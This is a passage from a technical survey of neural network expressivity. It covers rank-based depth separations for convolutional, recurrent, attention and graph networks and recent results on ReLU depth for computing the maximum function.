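In *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, Nadav Cohen and Amnon Shashua kept the wiring of the circuits but applied a ReLU to every weighted sum and pooled by taking the maximum. The output then has no coefficient tensor, so they chose M example patches, called templates, and evaluated the network on every way of filling the N positions with templates. The M^N outputs form a grid tensor. They again put the odd positions on the rows and the even ones on the columns, and compared the ranks of the resulting matrices.

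Depth still helps for some weights. For example, a network can have two templates and two channels, where each channel outputs 0 for a different template and 1 for the other. After max pooling over a pair of patches, a channel is 0 only if both patches are the template it maps to 0. The sum of the two channels is therefore 1 if the patches are the same and 2 if they differ. The maximum over all pairs is 1 if every pair matches and 2 otherwise. The matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 2 everywhere else, so it has full rank, 2^(N/2).

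In a network with one hidden layer, each channel outputs the largest of N numbers, one per patch. With M templates, the largest number over the odd positions can take at most MN/2 different values, so the channel's matrix has at most MN/2 different rows and therefore rank at most MN/2. With 64 patches and two templates, a shallow network needs at least 2^32/64 channels, or about 67 million, to reach rank 2^32. The bound for product circuits was 4.3 billion channels.

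However, the result no longer holds for almost all weights. Suppose the first patch of every pair always gives the larger value. Max pooling then discards the second patch each time, so the whole network depends on a single patch, and a shallow network can handle that with one channel. Small changes to the weights do not alter which value is larger, so random weights behave this way with positive probability. The proof assumes that the templates represent all patches well enough for classification. Cohen and Shashua argue from simulations, without a full proof, that this probability shrinks towards zero as the deep network gets more channels.

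Average pooling restricts what a network can express even more. If the last hidden layer averages the two halves of the input, the output is a function of the first half plus a function of the second. No such sum can compute whether the halves match, however wide the network is. Cohen and Shashua proved that networks with average pooling are not universal.

### Filters that overlap

In all these networks, the filters cover separate patches. *On the Expressive Power of Overlapping Architectures of Deep Learning* (Sharir and Shashua, 2017) lets them overlap. Mhaskar and Poggio were referring to this paper when they called the relation between rank and approximation unclear.

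If filters don't overlap, the left and right halves of an image are combined only in the last layer, so the rank of the matricization between the halves is at most the number of channels in the layer before that. An overlapping filter that straddles the middle can pair a patch on the left with one on the right. Each disjoint pair multiplies the rank, just as each pair of neighbours did in the odd-even matricization.

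Sharir and Shashua work out the common design that alternates B × B filters, moved one position at a time, with 2 × 2 pooling. They again assume product pooling. If the input grid is at least 5(B − 1) positions wide and every layer has at least 2M channels, then for almost all weights the rank between the halves is at least

M^((2B−1)²/4)

With M = 64, a circuit without overlaps needs at least about 190 billion channels in its next-to-last layer to produce the same grid tensor as an overlapping network with 3 × 3 filters, and more than 10^36 channels for 5 × 5 filters.

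They then trained ordinary ReLU networks with max pooling on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, after shifting or recolouring the images to make them harder to memorise. On shifted images, networks with 1 × 1 filters needed more than 2,048 channels to match the training accuracy of networks with 64 channels and filters wider than 2 × 2. On recoloured images, none of the networks with 1 × 1 filters matched even the smallest overlapping network, which had 2 × 2 filters and 16 channels.

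This supports the distinction between overlapping and separate filters, although neighbouring pixels in a network with 1 × 1 filters can interact only through max pooling, which alone may explain the gap. The result does not support the finer prediction, because overlapping networks with the same number of parameters reached about the same accuracy whatever their filter size, while the bound on the rank rises enormously with B. Sharir and Shashua suggest that a small overlap provides all the expressive power the task needs, and they acknowledge that overlaps may also make training easier.

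### Separation rank

A grid tensor depends on the choice of templates. Separation rank avoids this by working directly with the function. Split the inputs into two groups, x and y. The separation rank of f for this split is the smallest R for which

f(x, y) = g₁(x)·h₁(y) + … + g_R(x)·h_R(y)

The product xy has separation rank 1, x + y has rank 2, and (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² has rank 3. At rank 1, changing y only rescales the function of x, so the two groups of inputs barely interact. For the arithmetic circuits, the separation rank equals the rank of the coefficient tensor's matricization for the same split.

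To prove a lower bound on the separation rank R of f, one evaluates f for n values of x and n values of y. The resulting n × n matrix has rank at most R, because each term contributes a matrix of rank at most one. By this test, a single ReLU neuron, max(0, x + y), has infinite separation rank, which is one reason the theorems below are about networks that multiply.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a hidden state of R numbers at each step. In *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks*, Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2017) measured the network's memory by the separation rank between the first and second halves of the sequence. They assume the network multiplies the old state and the new input entry by entry, whereas a standard one adds them and applies a nonlinearity.

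With one layer, the later states and the output depend linearly on the R numbers in the state at the midpoint. The output is therefore a sum of R terms, each the product of one of those numbers and a function of the second half. This means the separation rank is at most R for any sequence length.

In a two-layer network, the second layer multiplies its own state by the first layer's state at every step. Over the second half of a sequence of length T, this produces products of T/2 numbers taken from the first layer's state at the midpoint, with repeats allowed. If that state has R = 10 numbers, there are 92,378 different products for a sequence of 20 items and about 10 million for a sequence of 40. Levine and colleagues prove that the separation rank of two-layer networks grows combinatorially with sequence length, and conjecture that it also grows combinatorially with the number of layers.

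In *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ziv (2020) tested common recurrent networks without the product assumption. One task, comparing the beginning of a sequence with its end, depends on exactly the split that the theorem is about. A network with three layers succeeded on sequences of 1,350 characters, while one with a single layer succeeded only up to 270. The advantage of depth was much smaller when the networks had to recognise handwritten digits from pixels in scrambled order. Three layers with 167,000 parameters reached 97.2% accuracy, and one layer with 187,000 reached 96.8%.

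### Self-attention

Self-attention is the core operation of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Each position in a text has a vector of d numbers, where d is the width. To update position i, a layer compares the vector at i with the vector at every position j, then adds up the vectors at all j, weighted by the results of the comparisons.

Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, removed the softmax (which turns the comparisons between positions into weights that sum to one), the ReLU and the normalization. Each remaining layer multiplies three vectors, one from position i and two from position j, so after L layers the output is a polynomial of degree 3^L. Since every position attends to every other in the same way, the separation rank is the same for all splits into equal halves, whereas in a convolutional circuit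 it is high between neighbours and low between distant regions.

The growth of the rank changes at a depth of L = log₃ d, where d is the network's width. Below this depth, the logarithm of the rank grows roughly as 3^L, so the rank increases double-exponentially with depth but polynomially with width. Above it, the logarithm of the rank lies between about dL/2 and 2dL, and width and depth contribute equally to it. The threshold is about 6 layers for a width of 768 and between 8 and 9 for a width of 12,288.

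To test this, Levine, Wies and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, including the operations the theory leaves out, with 6 to 48 layers and up to 600 million parameters. Extra layers helped only once the network was wide enough. The width required grew exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts, and its logarithm was almost perfectly linear in depth across the six depths they measured.

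However, the critical width triples with each added layer in the theory but grows by only 5.7% in the fit. The theory also does not explain their finding that small networks can be so deep that they do worse than shallower ones of the same size. They still used the fit to project that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, would have been better with 80 layers, although it is almost 300 times larger than any network they trained.

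*Which transformer architecture fits my data?* (2021) shows that a small vocabulary can also limit the separation rank. A transformer looks up a vector for each word or character in an embedding matrix. Above the threshold, the relevant width is the smaller of d and the rank of this matrix. A model that reads single bytes has a vocabulary of 256, so its embedding rank is at most 256, and increasing d beyond that adds little to the separation rank.

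### Graph networks

A graph network takes as input a graph with a list of numbers at each vertex. In every layer, each vertex combines its neighbours' numbers with its own. In *On the Ability of Graph Neural Networks to Model Interactions Between Vertices*, Razin, Verbin and Cohen (2022) show that if the vertices do this by multiplication, the separation rank depends mainly on how many walks the graph allows.

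Divide the vertices into two groups and call a vertex a boundary vertex if it has a neighbour in the other group. A walk moves from neighbour to neighbour, and may stay in place because each vertex counts as its own neighbour. For a network with L layers, the walk index of the division is the number of walks of L − 1 steps that start at a boundary vertex. If the network produces one output for the whole graph and has width D, then

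log(separation rank) ≤ log D · (4 · walk index + 1)

For almost all weights there is also a lower bound, which nearly matches on many standard graphs.

One example is a graph with two groups of 16 vertices, where every vertex is connected to all the others in its group and a single edge joins the groups. For a three-layer network, the division between the two groups has two boundary vertices and a walk index of 548. A division that cuts each group in half makes every vertex a boundary vertex and has a walk index of 8,258.

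Razin and colleagues turned this graph into a test. They cut two pictures of clothing into 16 patches each, placed the patches on the vertices, and trained networks to tell whether the pictures showed the same kind of item. In one version each picture had its own group of vertices. In the other, each group held half of both pictures, so the division between the pictures had the high walk index. Three common graph networks with ReLU gave these accuracies:

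| Network | Training, low index | Training, high index | Test, low index | Test, high index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.4% | 81.4% | 52.7% | 66.2% |
| GAT | 82.8% | 88.5% | 69.6% | 72.1% |
| GIN | 83.2% | 94.2% | 53.7% | 64.8% |

All three did better when the graph allowed more walks across the division that mattered for the task. This experiment comes closer than most to what Mhaskar and Poggio wanted, because it changes how well the graph suits the target while keeping the architecture fixed. But it measures accuracy on one constructed task, and the theorem gives no error value to compare with those accuracies.

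### What "cannot be approximated" means

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues also rules out approximating the deep circuit's function "arbitrarily well", measured by mean squared error. The lower bound on a shallow circuit's error depends on the deep circuit's weights, and no single positive bound holds for all of them.

Singular values show how small the distance can be. Every matrix has a list of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the number of non-zero ones is its rank. The closest matrix of rank Z lies at a distance of

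√(σ_(Z+1)² + σ_(Z+2)² + …)

where distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. Rank only counts the non-zero singular values, while the error depends on their size.

Take 64 patches that are single bits, and a deep circuit that multiplies the 32 factors

x₁x₂ + 0.01·(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

one for each pair of neighbours. The odd-even matricization has rank 2^32, so a shallow circuit needs 4.3 billion channels to compute this function exactly. Yet a single channel that computes x₁x₂⋯x₆₄ is exactly right when all bits are 1 and off by at most 0.01 everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error is 5.7% of the function's own root-mean-square size. Nearby weights give nearly the same function, so a positive volume of weights has this property. The theorem therefore cannot hold for almost all weights with a fixed relative tolerance of, say, 10%.

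For other weights the same argument gives a strong bound. Suppose each factor is instead 1 − 2x₁x₂, which is −1 if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. The product is then always 1 or −1, and all 2^32 singular values of its matricization are equal, so a shallow circuit with Z channels has a mean squared error of at least 1 − Z/2^32 over all bit strings. With a million channels the error is at least 0.9997, while a circuit that always outputs zero has an error of 1. The original function has the same rank, but one channel approximates it well.

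Cohen and Shashua point out that their rank bounds for ReLU networks also imply a positive distance, at least as large as the discarded singular values. They do not estimate the size of these singular values for typical weights.

### Infinite rank, small error

Now let x and y be two numbers between 0 and 1, and take

f(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²) = exp(−x²) · exp(−y²) · exp(2xy)

This function has infinite separation rank. Evaluating exp(2xy) at the points 0, 1/n, 2/n, … for both variables gives a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is exp(2ij/n²), the j-th power of exp(2i/n²). This is a Vandermonde matrix, and it is invertible because the numbers exp(2i/n²) are all different. The function's other factors, exp(−x²) and exp(−y²), only rescale rows and columns, so the matrix of the function's values also has full rank for every n.

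A function of two variables has singular values too, and they give the smallest possible root-mean-square error for a sum of Z terms by the same formula. For this function they are approximately:

| Terms | Last singular value included | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.126 | 0.0086 |
| 3 | 0.0086 | 0.00037 |
| 4 | 0.00037 | 0.000012 |

An explicit sum works nearly as well. With u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2, f = exp(−u²)·exp(−v²)·exp(2uv). The last factor expands as a power series with terms (2uv)^k/k!, each a function of u times a function of v. Keeping the first five terms of the series gives an approximation within 0.0002 of f at every point of the square.

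The function exp(−(100(x − y))²) also has infinite rank. It is a narrow ridge along the diagonal, and a good approximation takes on the order of a hundred terms. Mhaskar and Poggio's doubt is correct for rank alone, since two targets with the same rank can need very different numbers of terms for the same accuracy.

### A condition on the data

Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, replace rank with a quantity that takes the size of the singular values into account, and apply it to the data. Square the singular values of a matricization and divide them by their sum, so that they add up to one like probabilities. The entanglement is the entropy of these numbers,

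−(ρ₁ ln ρ₁ + ρ₂ ln ρ₂ + …)

a measure from quantum physics. Four equal singular values give ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The values 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0001 give 0.002, although the rank is 4 in both cases.

Their network merges its N inputs in the same order as the deep circuit of Cohen and colleagues and has width R throughout. Its weights again determine a coefficient tensor, W. The task is to predict a label y that is 1 or −1. Under a constraint on the size of W, the usual hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − y·output), reduces to 1 − y·output. Its average depends on the data only through one tensor,

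D = average of y · (x₁ ⊗ x₂ ⊗ … ⊗ x_N)

where ⊗ forms a product tensor from the input vectors. Minimizing the loss means pointing W in the same direction as D.

If the inputs are bits, each coded as one of two unit vectors, the entry of D for a bit string is the probability of that string times its average label, so D is the target function weighted by how often each input occurs. The condition on D therefore depends on both the target and the inputs, which answers the complaint that rank ignores the target, at least for this network.

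The condition concerns only the splits that match the network's tree, which separate a block of neighbouring inputs from the rest. Choose a tolerance ε of at most 1/4, and say that the network is within ε if W and D, both scaled to length one, are at most ε apart. Alexander and colleagues prove two statements:

- If the entanglement for some such split exceeds ln R + 2ε·ln m + 2√(2ε), where m is the smaller side of the matricization, no choice of weights brings the network within ε.
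- If the entanglement for every such split is at most ε²·ln R/(8N − 12), some choice of weights brings it within ε.

They describe this as a necessary and sufficient condition, but the two thresholds are far apart. For 64 bits, a width of 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the network fits if every entanglement is below 0.00014, and that it fails if the entanglement between the two halves is above 12.2, out of a possible 22.2. Between these thresholds, the theorem doesn't determine whether the network fits.

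A network of width 2 can exactly compute the product of the factors 1 − 2x₁x₂, one for each pair of uniformly random bits, when paired bits are next to each other. The theorem cannot certify this perfect fit, because the entanglement between one bit and the rest is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, thousands of times above the sufficient threshold. If the first bits of all pairs instead come before all the second bits, the entanglement between the halves is 22.2, and the theorem correctly rules out a good fit at width 1,000. The singular values imply that the best W is almost perpendicular to D.

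Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that a gap is unavoidable when only the entanglement is known. They can guarantee a good fit even at an entanglement of about ln R if the singular values after the R-th are small for every split. Here too, then, the quality of the fit depends on the sizes of the discarded singular values.

The distance between W and D compares the network with the best coefficient tensor of the same size, so a network can reach a distance of zero and still predict badly if the labels are mostly noise.

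They tested the idea on short audio recordings of spoken words by swapping randomly chosen positions, which raised the average entanglement of the training data. They then trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a transformer with local attention, and the accuracy of all three fell substantially as the number of swaps rose. This agrees with the theory, but shuffling destroys every kind of local structure, so the result does not show that entanglement was the cause. In a more useful test, they rearranged the inputs of several datasets to reduce a simpler, correlation-based stand-in for entanglement, and the accuracy of common networks improved.

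This work answers Mhaskar and Poggio for one family of networks by relating a tensor attached to the target to an approximation error in both directions. It uses singular values instead of rank and relies on products throughout. For ReLU networks, the evidence that low entanglement makes a target easier to approximate is still experimental.

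## Functions that networks of a given depth cannot represent or approximate

Researchers often study depth in ReLU networks by choosing a target function and proving that networks of a given depth cannot represent it exactly, or cannot approximate it to within a fixed error. With unlimited width, one hidden layer is enough for approximation, but exact representation can require two. When width is limited, an extra layer can greatly reduce the number of neurons needed for either.

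### Why one hidden layer cannot compute max(0, x, y)

A network with one hidden layer and inputs x and y computes an affine function plus a weighted sum of terms max(0, w₁x + w₂y + b). Each term bends along an entire line, and its slope changes by the same amount at every point of that line. If several neurons share a line, their bends can cancel, but only along the whole line. Apart from the points where lines cross, the network's output therefore bends along complete lines.

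The function max(0, x, y) bends along three rays that start at the origin. One of them is the half-line x = 0, y < 0, where the function changes from 0 to x. On the other half of that line, where y > 0, the function equals y on both sides and doesn't bend. A sum of functions that each bend along a complete line cannot bend along only half of one, so no ReLU network with one hidden layer computes max(0, x, y), however wide it is. The same argument works in any neighbourhood of the origin.

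A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot represent max(0, x, y). Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, points out that the original proof by Mukherjee and Basu overlooked neurons whose kinks lie on the same line and cancel, and gives a repaired proof. Two hidden layers are enough, since max(0, x, y) = max(0, y + max(0, x − y)).

### The conjecture that depth must grow

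Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved in 2005 that every piecewise linear function of n variables is a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 affine functions. A wide enough network can compute all the terms in parallel, so if k hidden layers can compute the maximum of n + 1 numbers, they can compute every piecewise linear function of n variables.

A network can compute the maximum of n numbers in log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up, by comparing the numbers in pairs and repeating with the larger of each pair. Christoph Hertrich, Amitabh Basu and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that no network can do it in fewer. The smallest open case was the maximum of five numbers, for which pairwise comparison needs three layers.

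For several years the partial results supported the conjecture. Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho proved it in 2023 for networks with integer weights. In *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth* (2025), Averkov, Hojny and Merkert showed that networks whose weights are decimal fractions need at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers.

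Egor Bakaev and colleagues then refuted the conjecture by cutting up a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, to find a network with two hidden layers that computes the maximum of five numbers. Computer searches extended the result to eight numbers in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026) and to twelve in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Rueß, Averkov and colleagues, 2026).

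Both searches combine blocks of the form

max(sum of k pairwise maxima, sum of k other pairwise maxima)

In each block, the first hidden layer computes pairwise maxima and the second compares two sums of them. The goal is to find a weighted sum of blocks that equals the maximum of all n inputs. Since the maximum does not depend on the order of the inputs, we can average the blocks over all orders and then check only sorted inputs. On these, the maximum of a pair is the later entry, so each block becomes a linear function plus ReLU terms. We then find the weights by solving linear equations that make the ReLU terms cancel and leave the largest input. For eight inputs, Wang and Basu's system has 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns.

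In October 2026, Brunck and colleagues settled the question by constructing a network with two hidden layers for every n. They combined this construction with Wang and Sun's theorem to get their result about all piecewise linear functions. Jakob Zimmermann, and separately Tallavarjula and Rastegar, found proofs at about the same time.

### Building a simplex out of pyramids

The proof translates functions into polytopes. The support function of a polytope maps each input x to the largest inner product of x with a point of the polytope, and it is piecewise linear. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the support function max(0, x₁, x₂), and the maximum of n numbers is the support function of a simplex with n corners.

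Adding two support functions corresponds to adding their polytopes point by point, and taking the maximum corresponds to finding the smallest convex shape that contains both polytopes. A single neuron corresponds to a line segment, so a sum of neurons corresponds to a sum of segments, such as a parallelogram or a box. The second hidden layer can join a box to a point outside it to form a pyramid. Brunck and colleagues call these shapes paramids, and the task is to build a simplex from them.

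Their main tool is a rule about cutting. If a cut divides a polytope into two parts, the support function of the whole plus that of the cut surface equals the sum of the support functions of the two parts. For example, moving the triangle with corners 0, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) along the third axis produces a prism. One cut divides the prism into a tetrahedron and a pyramid with a four-sided base. Solving for the tetrahedron gives

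max(0, x, y, z) = max(0, x, y) + max(0, z) + max(x, y, z) − max(z, max(x, y) + max(0, z))

At x = 1, y = 0, z = 2 the right-hand side is 1 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 2, which matches the left-hand side. The last term comes from the pyramid, and the others are maxima of three numbers or fewer. A tournament can also compute the maximum of four numbers in two layers, but the identity is useful because Brunck and colleagues extend its form to any n. They write the maximum of n numbers as a combination of pyramid terms and maxima of fewer numbers, which earlier steps have already handled.

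In their more concrete proof, they enlarge the simplex by a factor of n and shift it, so that its points are the lists of n numbers that add up to zero and are all at least −1. They then cut this simplex into regions according to which numbers are positive. Each region with exactly one negative number is a copy of the original simplex. Every other region is a sum of smaller simplices, so it contributes only maxima of fewer numbers.

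The remaining step is to build a suitable combination of these regions from pyramids. Brunck and colleagues use n!·2^(n−2) pyramids, each with a plus or minus sign, and count with these signs how often they cover a given point. Suppose the smallest number at that point is −t. The other n − 1 numbers add up to t, so in any order they are the steps of a walk from 0 to t. In the signed count, all walks cancel except those that step up whenever they are below t and down whenever they are above it. The order of the upward steps and the order of the downward steps determine exactly one such walk. If s numbers are positive, s!·(n − 1 − s)! walks remain, so the count is the same everywhere in a region. Each of the n copies of the simplex gets the coefficient (n − 1)!, up to sign, and dividing the total by n! gives one simplex. An AI system also wrote out this proof in Lean, a language in which a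 computer checks every step.

Networks of unlimited width can represent only three classes of functions, depending on their depth. Networks without hidden layers compute affine functions, and those with one hidden layer compute sums of functions that bend along complete hyperplanes. Two hidden layers are enough for every piecewise linear function, so further layers can only reduce the number of neurons needed.

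### The price of using only two layers

*Two Hidden Layers Suffice* gives the most explicit sizes. Its construction, the Caterpillar Net, is named after trees that have a central path with leaves attached to it. Every such tree on the inputs determines a pyramid, whose base has one edge for each edge of the tree. For N inputs the first hidden layer has N(N − 1)/2 + N + 1 neurons, nearly all of which compare two inputs. The second layer has one neuron for each pyramid or relevant face of a pyramid, and there are a great many:

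| Inputs | Tournament | Caterpillar, first layer | Caterpillar, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 neurons in 2 layers | 11 | 314 |
| 6 | 17 neurons in 3 layers | 22 | 315,872 |
| 8 | 21 neurons in 3 layers | 37 | 497 million |
| 10 | 31 neurons in 4 layers | 56 | 1.25 trillion |

These widths are not the smallest possible. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a network that computes the maximum of six numbers with 17 neurons in the first hidden layer and 41 in the second. Myrisiotis (2026) notes in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* that nobody has shown that any known two-layer construction has total size polynomial in n, counting every weight and its digits. But he obtains polynomial size with on the order of log n / log log n hidden layers, slightly fewer than a tournament uses.

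Computing the maximum of many numbers with two hidden layers also requires weights whose denominators have several different prime factors. Averkov and colleagues proved that if a prime p divides none of the denominators, the maximum of n numbers needs at least log_p n hidden layers, so two are enough only if n is at most p². For 100 numbers, each of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 must therefore divide at least one denominator. Ordinary floating-point numbers are fractions whose denominators are powers of two, so no network with two hidden layers and floating-point weights computes the maximum of ten numbers exactly.

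With integer weights, the original conjecture remains true, so K hidden layers can compute the maximum of n numbers if and only if n is at most 2^K. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, measured how far integer weights fall short using the smallest positive whole multiple of the maximum that two hidden layers can compute with them. For six numbers this is twice the maximum, so halves are the only fractions needed. For seven numbers it is either two or six times the maximum, but which of the two is not known.

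### How wide must a shallow network be?

Safran used graph theory to prove lower bounds on the width. Given a network with two hidden layers that computes the maximum of d inputs, Safran removes all its constants, at most doubling its width, and ensures that every first-layer neuron gives non-zero weights to at least two inputs. Safran then marks one such pair of inputs for each of these neurons. Mantel's theorem states that a graph on d points with more than d²/4 edges contains a triangle. If the network has too few neurons, more than d²/4 pairs are unmarked, so there are three inputs among which no pair is marked.

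Every first-layer neuron then gives a non-zero weight to some input outside these three. Setting the outside inputs to suitable, very negative values fixes whether each neuron is on or off, whatever values between 0 and 1 the three remaining inputs take. The first layer then computes an affine function and can be merged into the second layer. This leaves a network with one hidden layer that computes the maximum of three numbers, which no such network can do. The width must therefore be at least about d²/8, or roughly 1,225 neurons for 100 inputs.

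Repeating the argument layer by layer gives a bound for deeper networks. With L ≥ 2 hidden layers, the width must be at least

0.1·d^(1 + 1/(2^(L−1) − 1))

as long as L + 1 is at most log₂ log₂ d. The exponent is 2 for two hidden layers, 4/3 for three and 8/7 for four.

Shunqi Lu (2026) gave a sharper bound for networks with two hidden layers, showing that the first layer needs at least N(N − 1)/2 − ⌊4N/3⌋ neurons, which is 4,817 for 100 inputs. The Caterpillar Net has 5,051, so its first layer is close to the minimum. No lower bound that grows with N is known for the second layer, so the trillion neurons in the table could be necessary or could be an artefact of the construction.

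*Every Layer Counts*, also by Safran, however, proves that two hidden layers need exponential width to compute a different function. A network with three hidden layers can compute this function of d inputs with widths at most C·d⁴, 2d and 1, where C is a constant. Any network with two hidden layers that matches it whenever all inputs are between −1 and 1 needs at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons in its first layer, or about 18 million for 30 inputs.

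The construction starts from max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|), a peak over the origin. The argument uses the points whose first d − 1 coordinates are ±1/(d − 1) and whose last coordinate is 0. On a suitable two-dimensional slice through such a point, with coordinates x and y measured from it, the peak equals max(0, min(x, y)) nearby, which equals max(0, x) + max(0, y) − max(0, x, y). One hidden layer can compute the first two terms. If it could also compute the peak near the point, it could compute max(0, x, y) near the origin, which is impossible. So no network with one hidden layer matches the peak in a neighbourhood of any of these points. If a network with two hidden layers computes the peak, each of these points must lie on the hyperplane of some first-layer neuron. Otherwise the first layer would be affine near the point and could merge with the second, leaving a network with one hidden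 layer that matches the peak there.

There are 2^(d−1) such points, but they initially all lie on the hyperplane x_d = 0. Safran uses one more hidden layer to shift each point slightly, so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. At least 2^(d−1)/d neurons are then necessary. Brunck and colleagues proved that some network with two hidden layers computes the function, so the third layer reduces the number of neurons needed but isn't required to compute it.

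### Eldan and Shamir's Fourier argument

These bounds don't measure how closely a smaller network can approximate the target. Safran cites a result that a network with two hidden layers of width on the order of d² can approximate the maximum with arbitrarily small mean squared error, provided the weights may grow. Proving a lower bound on the error therefore requires a different target function.

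In 2016, Eldan and Shamir found a function that two hidden layers of polynomial width can compute, but that one hidden layer needs exponential width to approximate within a constant error. Their argument uses the Fourier transform, which expresses a function as a combination of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector, which points in the direction the wave oscillates and is longer for faster oscillations.

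A neuron in the first hidden layer depends on the input only through one weighted sum, so its output varies in a single direction. The frequency vectors in its Fourier transform therefore all lie on one line through the origin, and those of a network with one hidden layer of k neurons lie on k such lines.

Eldan and Shamir measure error under a probability distribution with density φ², where φ is the function whose Fourier transform equals 1 on a ball of radius R and 0 outside it. They choose R so that the ball has volume one, which makes φ² integrate to one. The mean squared error between a network f and a target g is then the integral of (fφ − gφ)². The Fourier transform preserves such integrals, so the error can also be computed from the Fourier transforms of fφ and gφ. The k lines through the origin that contain the frequencies of f have no volume, but multiplying f by φ spreads each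 frequency over a ball of radius R. The frequencies of fφ therefore lie in k tubes of radius R around those lines.

The target depends almost only on the distance from the origin, and it oscillates quickly as that distance grows. Its frequencies are spread evenly over all directions, and a constant share of them have length at least 2R. A tube of radius R meets the sphere of radius 2R in two opposite caps that extend 30° from the tube's axis. The caps together cover at most 1/2^(d−1) of the sphere, and the tube covers an even smaller share of larger spheres. With d = 50 inputs, a million tubes cover less than two billionths of the directions. Nearly all of the target's high frequencies therefore fall outside the tubes, where the network's output has no frequencies, so they count fully towards the error.

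A second hidden layer avoids the problem. The first layer approximates the squares x₁², …, x_d², using a few neurons for each. Every neuron in the second layer receives their sum, the squared distance from the origin, so the second layer only has to approximate a function of one number.

The proof relies on each neuron varying in a single direction, which is no longer true in the second hidden layer. It took another ten years to prove an exponential gap between two larger fixed depths.

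### An exponential gap at every depth

In *Every Layer Counts* (August 2026), Safran proved that removing one hidden layer can greatly increase the width a network needs, whatever its depth. For every d ≥ 2 and L ≥ 1, there is a target function with values between 0 and 1, and a distribution over its d inputs, for which this happens. A network with L + 1 hidden layers and width at most C·d⁴, for a constant C, computes the target exactly. Any network with L hidden layers and width at most 2^d/(2dL) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. With 40 inputs and L = 2, two hidden layers therefore fail at widths up to 6.9 billion, while three need a width of at most 2.6 million times C.

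A network without hidden layers can compute only affine functions, so it cannot represent the tent max(0, 1 − |x₁|). If the inputs are uniformly distributed on the cube with coordinates between −1 and 1, the best affine approximation is the constant 1/2, with a mean squared error of 1/12.

To make the target harder, Safran places a small copy of it near each of the 2^d corners of a cube. He displaces each copy slightly from its corner, because one hyperplane could cut through half of the copies if they sat exactly at the corners. After the displacement, no d + 1 of the centres lie on a common hyperplane. He also makes the copies exponentially small in d³, so that no hyperplane meets more than d of them. One extra hidden layer of width at most proportional to d⁴ maps every small cube back onto the original one, so the layers that computed the old target can be reused unchanged. The inputs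 are uniformly distributed over the small cubes.

In a network with one hidden layer of width w, the neurons' hyperplanes meet at most w·d of the 2^d copies. On each remaining copy, every neuron is either on throughout or off throughout, so the network is affine there and approximates a complete tent with error at least 1/12. With ten inputs and 51 neurons, the hyperplanes meet at most 510 of the 1,024 copies, so the average error is at least (514/1,024)/12, or about 0.042.

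For a larger L, Safran applies the copying step L times, so that each copy contains 2^d smaller copies of the previous target. On every copy that the first layer's hyperplanes miss, a network with L hidden layers collapses to one with L − 1, and its target there is the previous one. Each layer of the network loses at most a share w·d/2^d of the copies, which gives

error ≥ (1/12)·(1 − w·d/2^d)^L

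If w is at most 2^d/(2dL), the bracket is at least 1 − 1/(2L) and its L-th power is at least 1/2, which gives the bound of 1/24. The constant function 1/2 has an error of 1/12 on all these targets, so a network that is one layer too shallow can at best halve this error, even with width 2^d/(2dL).

Mhaskar and Poggio objected that such proofs do not address the structure of the target. The target here does have a simple structure. It applies L copying maps in sequence and then a tent, and the efficient network computes one of these steps per layer. However, each copying map takes all d inputs, while Mhaskar and Poggio's theory concerns functions built from pieces that each take few variables.

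### Binary inputs

All these arguments rely on real-valued inputs, which can lie arbitrarily close to a hyperplane on either side. Krishnan and Mossel prove a lower bound for inputs that are strings of n bits. Their target function starts at 1 and multiplies by √2 if the first bit is 1, by √3 if the second bit is 1, and so on through the first n primes.

A deep network can do this one factor at a time. If a is the product so far, x is the next bit and p is its prime, then

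max(0, a − M·x) + max(0, √p·a − M·(1 − x))

equals a if x = 0 and √p·a if x = 1, as long as M is large enough to switch off the unwanted term. This takes n hidden layers with two neurons each, plus whatever the network needs to carry the unused bits forward.

Krishnan and Mossel get the lower bound by counting paths. The output of a ReLU network is a sum with one possible term for each path from an input bit or a constant to the output. Each term is the product of the weights along its path, and it is included only if the path starts at a constant or at a bit equal to 1 and all its neurons are on. The output on any input is therefore the sum of a subset of the same fixed numbers, one for each path. A network with L hidden layers of width w ≥ n has on the order of w^(L+1) paths.

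The target takes 2^n different values, the square roots of all products of distinct primes among the first n. By a classical theorem, none of these square roots is a linear combination of the others with rational coefficients. Sums of K fixed numbers can produce at most K values that are independent in this sense, so the network needs at least 2^n paths. For 60 bits, the width must be at least about a million with two hidden layers and about a thousand with five, up to a constant factor.

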